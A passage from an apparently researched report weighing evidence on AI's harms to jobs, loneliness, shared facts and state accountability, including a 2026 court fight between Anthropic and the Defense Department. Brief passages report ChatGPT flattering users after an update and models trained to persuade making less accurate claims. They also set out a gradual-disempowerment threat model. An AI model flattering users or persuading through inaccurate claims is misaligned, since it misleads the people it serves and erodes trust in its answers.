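Fan proposes linking people's AI use records, shared with their consent, to regular tests of what they can do without AI. The study would randomly vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Governments could help by introducing AI lessons and tools in some schools a year or two before others. Beijing required its AI course in every school from the same month, so the city has no schools without the course to use as a comparison.

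## Employment data and surveys on jobs, loneliness and trust

Job loss and social fracture, two more harms on Bellafiore's list, affect whole societies, so researchers look for them in payroll records and surveys as well as in experiments. Social fracture means a loss of social cohesion, which researchers can make concrete by asking whether people can get secure work, how much contact and friendship they have, and whether they trust institutions and agree on basic facts.

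Academic writing on the subject is pessimistic but mostly theoretical. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, nearly all from before 2025. Of those on social cohesion, 51 per cent predicted that AI would damage it, but 64 per cent were conceptual and had no data of their own. Better evidence has appeared since, most of it about jobs.

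### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

An occupation is "exposed" to AI if a chatbot could greatly speed up many of its tasks. Software development and office work are highly exposed, while roofing is not. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records to track between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones.

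The August 2026 update puts the shortfall at 19 per cent, but it uses a simpler measure, on which the earlier figure would have been 15 per cent. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by 11 per cent in the more exposed jobs and grew by 10 per cent in the rest. For every 100 young people in the more exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other jobs.

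Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of it emerged before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring, as the original 13 per cent did, now depend more on how the calculation is set up. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates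 had peaked.

### What Danish records show

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accountants, journalists, programmers and teachers. They matched the workers' answers to official records, which include their pay, up to December 2024. They compared people who had started using chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT came out.

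The researchers found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9 per cent more than non-users, but that gap existed before ChatGPT. Even people who said they saved more than an hour a day earned no more as a result. Most users spent the time they saved on other work, some of which AI had created. Teachers, for example, now spend time detecting homework written by chatbots, and a tenth of those who had never used AI reported new work because of it.

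In Denmark, as in the United States, young workers' share of jobs fell in several occupations exposed to AI. But firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut early-career jobs more than other firms. On Humlum and Vestergaard's most pessimistic reading, adoption by those firms explains only 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-percentage-point fall in early-career workers' share of employment, or about a quarter.

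The Danish study compares firms with and without chatbots, so it would miss the damage if every employer stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work soon. Its records also end before companies had agents that can finish a day's programming on their own. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours through the end of 2024, but weak evidence about 2026.

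Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found a different result in American résumés covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. They inferred adoption from job advertisements for people with AI skills, whereas the Danish researchers asked workers directly. This might explain part of the disagreement, because a firm that advertises for AI specialists is probably reorganising more than one that only encourages its staff to use a chatbot.

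### The rest of the Nordic evidence

Interest rates are the main rival explanation, because central banks raised them sharply in 2022 and employers then hired less. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, which makes it possible to separate the two causes. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, examined 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements and found that the decline started with the rate rise. Any further drop in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release was small enough to be due to chance.

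The mix of workers did change, however. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 5.5 per cent relative to other occupations at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 had risen 1.3 per cent. The average effect was about twice as large for young women as for young men. Lodefalk and colleagues advise caution because employment trends in exposed and unexposed jobs already differed before ChatGPT. For the youngest workers, though, the earlier trend ran in the opposite direction to the later fall.

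The results from Norway and Finland are different again. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) used records of all private-sector jobs in Norway. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. Young software developers had lost ground, but it was not clear that young people in exposed jobs as a whole had. A second Norwegian study, reported by the university NTNU, found effects on the young too small to distinguish from chance. In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026), Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the American analysis and attributed the changes in Finland to the size of each generation.

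| Country | Data up to | Young workers in exposed jobs | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June 2026 | 19% fewer than if they had kept pace with other jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Sweden | Early 2025 | 5.5% fall relative to other jobs at the same employer | Lodefalk and colleagues |
| Denmark | December 2024 | Falls in several occupations, but no larger at firms encouraging AI use | Humlum and Vestergaard |
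| Norway | February 2026 | No clear gap overall | Hernæs and Kostøl |

The studies define exposure to AI and youth differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Together, they suggest that AI is very unlikely to have caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, but fairly likely to have reduced job opportunities for beginners in some countries. That would harm people starting out and could later lead to a shortage of experienced workers.

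AI also has benefits for workers. In an earlier study of about 5,000 customer-service agents, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent, and by considerably more for beginners. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, although people often change occupation for better pay. AI may therefore help beginners who already have jobs while making it harder for other beginners to find work.

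### Loneliness and the direction of cause

Chatbots can keep isolated people company, but they can also replace conversations with other people by taking up time or answering questions.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. How long people chose to spend mattered more than any of these differences. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more.

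Participants chose how long they used the chatbot, so the trial can't show that long use made them lonely. It also had no group without a chatbot, so any average change over the month might have happened anyway.

The same difficulty affects a much larger survey by the polling company Gallup. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that it covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who treated it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI companions must have human friends too.

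Loneliness and the use of AI companions could be linked even if companions did no harm. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely try an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the others. Then 100 of the 300 users are lonely, or 33 per cent, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users, or 14 per cent. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, although the companion made nobody lonelier. Something else, such as moving to a new city or being depressed, could also cause both the loneliness and the use.

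Following the same people over time helps. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a summary on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Lonelier people turned to chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more later became lonelier. Even this kind of study can't rule out a third cause, such as an illness that worsens over the year.

The best test of whether AI use makes people lonelier is to take AI away from people chosen at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Half gave up AI for two weeks and the rest for one day, while software blocked more than 30 AI assistants. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the others by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average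 person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people face to face, and they worked about as much as before.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84 per cent used it mainly for productivity, and some said that when they went without it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. So AI may reduce human contact even among people who don't use it for companionship, by giving them fewer small reasons to ask others for help.

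The effect is modest, though, and giving up AI did not improve people's mood or wider wellbeing. Participants knew they had given up AI and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. They had also agreed in advance to do without AI for $40 a week, which people who rely on it heavily might refuse. The heaviest daily users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, which counts against reading the OpenAI–MIT result as proof that long hours cause loneliness.

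For isolated people, the alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all. According to Moen, short sessions with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can know what would have happened to those 30 without the app, but policymakers considering a ban on companion chatbots would need to take them into account. A milder rule, like the break after two hours in China's draft, would leave the service available to them.

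### Persuasion, fakes and shared facts

AI can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, made it only slightly more persuasive.

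AI's ability to persuade can also bring people closer to the facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Whether persuasive AI damages agreement on facts therefore depends on who instructs it and for what purpose. Participants in both experiments were paying attention because they had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign has to get voters to start the conversation.

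Evidence of harm from fake images and video is weaker than the alarm about them suggests. Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans a fabricated political scandal and found that a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, deceived people no more than the same story in text or audio. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of AI-made content during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no sign that these had changed a result.

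Fakes may do more damage by making people doubt what is true than by deceiving them. In a 2020 study, Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Those who saw the deceptive versions were not much more likely to believe it, but they were more often unsure, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested how people respond when a politician dismisses a true story as fake. The lie won back some support when the story was in text, but not when it was on video.

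Most of these null results come from studies of fakes made with tools that people would now find crude. Anyone can now make a much more convincing video for almost nothing, and a politician caught on camera can more plausibly claim the footage is fake than in 2022. The results are only a reason to doubt that fakes had already done great harm by 2024.

Falling trust is an even poorer measure of AI's effects, because much of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In 1964, 77 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do right most of the time, according to the Pew Research Center. By 2019, only 17 per cent did.

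### What citizens say about the trade

One poll gives limited evidence on whether citizens would accept harm for the sake of security, as Bellafiore's argument would require. In the October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. But the question did not mention China, and people who think AI is developing too fast could still want America to stay ahead.

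In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours caution, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. This wording favoured caution, because respondents could choose it for the sake of national security without giving anything up.

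A 2025 Gallup survey is harder to dismiss because Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. In it, 80 per cent of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted faster development even if it meant fewer rules.

The pollsters didn't ask people whether they would accept Chinese domination in exchange for safety, and few would. Voters also can't tell a pollster how likely a given rule is to cause that domination, which is the p in the safeguard condition. Still, the answers suggest that most Americans place substantial value on avoiding harm at home and would give up some speed for it. The poll results are roughly what we would expect if officials were racing because they felt less of the harm than the public does.

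### Racing or using

Denmark builds none of the leading AI models, but its workers adopt chatbots about as readily as Americans do, and most of them use ChatGPT. Norway doesn't build leading models either, and it ranks third in the world for AI use in a Microsoft report that Hernæs and Kostøl cite. Both countries help test Bellafiore's fourth step, that the technology harms the people of the state that develops it. If the harm came from taking part in the race, Danes and Norwegians should have avoided it.

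Countries outside the AI race have not clearly escaped its harms. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground in Sweden as well as in the United States, but not clearly in Norway or Finland. The race doesn't explain the difference between the Nordic countries, since none of them is competing for the lead. Differences in interest rates, labour law and dates of measurement are more likely explanations. For loneliness, the argument that staying out of the race offers no protection rests on how the harm would arise. If people see less of each other because they ask a chatbot instead of a colleague, it makes no difference whether an American or a Danish company trained the chatbot.

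So if Denmark forbade its companies to train large models, it might protect nobody. It would be like the state in the game models that holds back alone and suffers the harm anyway. The United States has more influence because it makes the products. But if American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, Americans could download a Chinese model about three months behind, so stopping would gain only a short delay.

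The race could still make these products worse for everyone, including people in countries outside it. Companies under pressure release products early and design them to keep users coming back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. That pressure came from competition for customers, which would exist without rivalry between governments. Rivalry is more plausibly to blame when it leads a government to drop a protection, as may have happened with Rytr and its fake reviews.

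If the harm comes from how AI is used, a government can restrict that use and continue developing the technology. In 2025 the Danish government proposed giving people legal rights over their face and voice, so they could have deepfakes of themselves taken down. The United States could adopt such a law, or a limit on companion apps for children, without delaying the training of new models.

Bellafiore has a stronger case on jobs, because a government that kept AI out of offices to save entry-level jobs would also delay the economic gains. Some ways of protecting workers may even backfire. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 6.1 per cent on average after ChatGPT's release. They fell by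 more in countries with stricter rules on dismissal, probably because employers hesitate to hire people they might not need and could not easily let go.

Denmark makes it fairly easy to dismiss workers, but it supports them generously while they are unemployed and pays for their retraining. Such a policy costs taxpayers money but doesn't discourage firms from adopting AI. It would do less for a 23-year-old who has never had a job. A subsidy to employers that take on trainees might work better in that case.

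## Evidence on whether AI makes states less answerable to citizens

Workers whose jobs go to machines lose income and may also lose political influence, because a government that doesn't need people no longer has to keep them content. This is the usual explanation of how AI could produce the most serious harm on Bellafiore's list, a state with more power over its own people. State accountability means the ability of citizens, courts and legislatures to learn what a government does, to limit it and to replace it. If AI weakened that ability, citizens would also find it harder to reverse the other harms.

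### Why rulers bargain with the people they rule

The American sociologist Charles Tilly described how European rulers bargained with their subjects in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). The rulers were often at war and needed soldiers, food and money. Their subjects resisted by hiding grain, dodging taxes and sometimes revolting. Rulers could use force, but it was expensive, so many made concessions instead. Over several centuries these included parliaments, courts and eventually pensions and votes. A late example came in 1971, when the United States lowered the voting age to 18 while drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

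Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could undo this bargain without a coup or an AI rebellion. States depend on people to pay taxes, do the work, and staff the army and the civil service. If AI did most of this, strikes and tax revolts would lose their force, and a ruler would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Each step could look sensible, since the AI would be cheaper or better than the people it replaced. As people lost influence in one area, they would also find it harder to keep it in others. For example, a state that drew its revenue from a few AI companies would have more reason to listen to them than to voters.

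Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by analogy with countries that live off oil. A government with oil revenue has less need to educate its people or to ask for their consent to taxes. They expect AI to have this effect on both governments and companies. They think strong institutions can prevent it, as in Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

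A simple calculation, not theirs, shows how suddenly the bargain could break down. Suppose a ruler gains 100 from the population's cooperation and has to give up 30 in rights and services to keep it. If machines can replace half of what people provide, their cooperation is still worth 50 and the ruler keeps the bargain. If machines can replace 80 per cent, their cooperation is worth only 20 and the ruler abandons the bargain. People could therefore keep their influence until late in the process, so their influence today is weak evidence about the next twenty years.

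The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Tilly himself stressed that rulers in places such as Russia recruited soldiers mostly by coercion, so needing people doesn't guarantee them rights. The oil analogy is also disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 no sign that growing resource income made them more autocratic. Many rich democracies ended conscription in the late twentieth century and their citizens kept the vote, but those states still needed taxpayers. Individual income and payroll taxes supply about four-fifths of American federal revenue, so nobody has yet seen what a democracy does when it needs neither its citizens' labour nor their money.

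### The garrison state that America mostly avoided

An older theory starts from fear of a foreign enemy. In 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a "garrison state", in which specialists in violence would replace businessmen and politicians as rulers. Bombers had put every civilian in danger, so rulers could demand obedience from everyone in the name of defence. Lasswell expected them to rely on propaganda, compulsory labour and votes with no real choice. He thought this probable but not inevitable. His garrison state would put everybody to work, whereas Kulveit, Drago and Laine worry about a state that has no use for most people.

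The Cold War tested Lasswell's prediction. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, argued in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union did not turn the United States into a garrison state because Americans distrusted central power, their constitution divided it, and taxpayers and businesses had the means to resist. Congress never put Harry Truman's plan for universal military training into effect. Private firms, not state arsenals, came to make most weapons. Defence spending fell from about 14 per cent of national income in 1953 to about 5 per cent in the late 1970s.

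Friedberg also argues that these limits helped the United States win, because they left it with a more productive economy while the Soviet state exhausted its own. This is strong historical evidence against Bellafiore's all-or-nothing choice, since a state protected its citizens from some demands of the rivalry and did better for it. But it is one case, and the United States had its institutions before the rivalry began.

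Those institutions also failed some citizens. The FBI harassed Martin Luther King and other civil rights leaders. From 1945 to 1975 American intelligence agencies obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from telegraph companies without warrants. A Senate committee exposed these programmes in 1975, and three years later Congress set up a special court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. At the peak of the telegram programme, analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. A language model could read every message, so a shortage of analysts no longer limits surveillance as it did in the Cold War.

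### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed study of AI and political control is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government stay in control, and whether the government's purchases help the firms that make the technology.

"AI-tocracy" uses 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 to identify where each episode happened. The reports come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. The paper also uses almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to identify purchases of facial recognition by the police and other security agencies. Local purchases of the software, and of the high-resolution cameras it needs, rose in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

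It is harder to show that facial recognition reduced later protest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could suggest that cameras cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. Weather that usually favours protest was followed by less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. This suggests that the technology worked, though those places may also have had better police in other respects.

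To measure innovation, Beraja and colleagues counted the software products that AI firms registered with the government. Firms produced about 49 per cent more in the two years after winning a contract than before it. The increase included products for private customers as well as for the state, and the firms became more likely to export. The researchers found no detectable loss to AI firms without contracts. One likely reason for the gains is that the police have large amounts of data, which improves facial recognition, and firms can reuse code written for the police in products for shops.

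Together, these results point to a loop in which unrest leads officials to buy surveillance technology, the purchases help suppliers improve it, and the better technology makes unrest easier to suppress. Autocrats have often feared new technology because it could strengthen their opponents. But if control at home and technological progress reinforce each other, a rival government can pursue both at once, which supports Bellafiore's fear of a competitor with fewer scruples.

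However, democracies could get the innovation without copying the repression. The suppliers gained money and data from their contracts, and a government could provide both through contracts for reading hospital scans or inspecting bridges. Not all Chinese progress in AI comes from police work, either. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. The study covers one technology in one country, before the spread of chatbots. It therefore shows that such a loop can exist, but not that AI strengthens every autocracy or that democracies are bound to follow.

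The harm may also have reached countries outside the race. In later work on international trade, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest at home. These countries' institutions weakened over the same period, but the imports may not have been the cause, because a government that was already becoming more repressive would also have wanted to buy the technology.

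### How far Chinese surveillance still depends on people

Xu Xu tested the bargaining theory more directly in 2021. Under this theory, a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everyone fairly happy, for instance by paying for schools and roads, but once it can identify them, it can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest. Xu compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After a system arrived, local governments spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods, which suggests that surveillance makes even people who never protest worse off.

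The harshest use has been in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where the authorities detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch examined a police app there in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

But even in China the technology has not replaced human informants. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that between 0.73 and 1.1 per cent of the population are informants, perhaps 15 million people. The top of that range is close to the rate in East Germany in 1989, when the secret police had about 189,000 informants in a population of 16 million. Pei thinks the system works mainly because the Communist Party has an organisation in nearly every neighbourhood and workplace, which few other dictatorships could reproduce by buying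 cameras.

Surveillance did not prevent protests against Covid restrictions in many Chinese cities in November 2022. Police later used phone records and cameras to find participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks of the protests. The protests were probably not the only cause, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, but the state did change course after mass opposition.

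Repression can also reduce the data that AI needs to recognise dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang has argued that people in a repressive state hide their opinions, which leaves less information for training a model. Newer models may partly overcome this problem, because they can interpret hints that a keyword filter would miss. In February 2025 the American company OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring Western social media for protests against China.

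### What Anthropic and the Pentagon asked for

In the United States, a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how much say anyone outside the government has over military AI. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the negotiations. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. The department gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up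 to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can, for instance, buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few analysts can examine only a little of this data, but AI could combine such records into a file on almost everybody, and much of that might be lawful.

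On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and the company's worries "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

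Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose that ban.

### The security reasons

The department's main written justification is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to the company's criticism in the press. In a later statement to the court, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real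 time to get an exception to one of the limits. This was a reasonable complaint about the terms on offer, because a commander facing incoming missiles could hardly wait for a company's approval.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the government's case in general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks that a supplier of essential AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Hegseth wrote in his announcement that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Citizens can't vote Amodei out, and a company could use the same kind of contract to block a policy that most voters want.

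Some of the technical fears look poorly supported. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on the department's systems. Any new version has to pass the department's own tests before it runs there. The government's other conduct also fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic was hostile. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that they were "very close". Officials then discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The government's lawyers offered Lin no evidence to explain the difference in treatment, though a government might reasonably trust a company with defensive cybersecurity but not with its weapons.

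### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the ban. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). A separate order by Lin (2026) left the department free to do so and to switch to other AI companies. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

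On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Four weeks later, two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) ruled for the government.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 law on national security systems | A 2018 law on the security of federal technology purchases |
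| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No, because openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage | Yes, because Claude might not perform as the department needed |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because of the contract, not the criticism |
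| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, but on free speech the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's argument, in which Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the timing: Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, and the department had kept giving it work until the negotiations failed. Lin gave more weight to Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and to the breadth of the ban, which went far beyond replacing one supplier.

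The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the department's action. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress's record described different threats. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The case was still open in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

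Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move away from Claude was nearly complete. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the department will have operated without the company's limits for a long time.

The lawsuits made public the department's reasons, which it had not disclosed to Anthropic beforehand, and revealed that Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the required discussion of milder measures. Citizens of China have no comparable way to challenge their government's security agencies. But the appeals court also treated Claude's built-in refusals as a reason to exclude it, because they had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such case, in which a health agency was using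 the commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. If courts treat a machine's refusal as a security risk, AI that replaces soldiers and officials may lack their ability to refuse an improper order.

People who build AI still have some of the bargaining power that Tilly described. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the department can't easily replace all of them. That power will shrink as AI does more of the work of building AI. Competition between companies already limits it, as when OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

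### Whether rivalry required the contested uses

In a January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth had argued that, in a race, moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy required "any lawful use" terms in the department's contracts. But the department never said that it had to watch Americans or remove humans from decisions to kill to keep up with China. On 26 February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted it little, and the disagreement was mainly about who should have final authority. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company's contract reflected similar principles, although Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

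The United States would probably lose little to China by forgoing mass surveillance of its own people. Anthropic had already agreed to foreign intelligence work, and investigators can get a court order to watch a suspected spy. An earlier programme, in which the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, also provides some evidence. In 2014 an independent federal board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The programme was aimed at terrorists rather than a rival state, but officials had also defended it as essential.

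Rivalry is a better argument for autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage. A country that insisted on human approval for every strike might lose to one that did not. Even so, Anthropic's limit would not have stopped the United States from building such drones, because they can use small specialised models from other suppliers. While Claude remained unreliable at choosing targets, using it to choose them could have killed American troops or civilians without helping to win a war. That reason for the limit will weaken if the models become reliable.

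The ban may have harmed American capabilities more than the limits would have, since it deprived the department of a model whose abilities its secretary admired. Anthropic's supporters, including the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, made a similar argument to the appeals court, saying that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Seventeen former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Bellafiore works, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

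All of this evidence concerns what a contract would permit. It can't show how often American agencies use AI to watch citizens, or whether other democracies would treat a reluctant supplier the same way.

### AI that helps citizens, and the danger of losing

AI can also make governments easier to watch. Volunteers in Brazil launched a program in 2016 that checks the expense claims of members of Congress and publicises suspicious ones. The news organisation CalMatters uses AI to track what California's legislators say in hearings, how they vote and who gives them money. AI can improve public services too. California requires its counties to find and strike out old clauses in property deeds that barred non-white residents. Stanford researchers built a model that searched 5.2 million pages of deeds for Santa Clara County, and they estimated that it saved about 86,500 hours of work.

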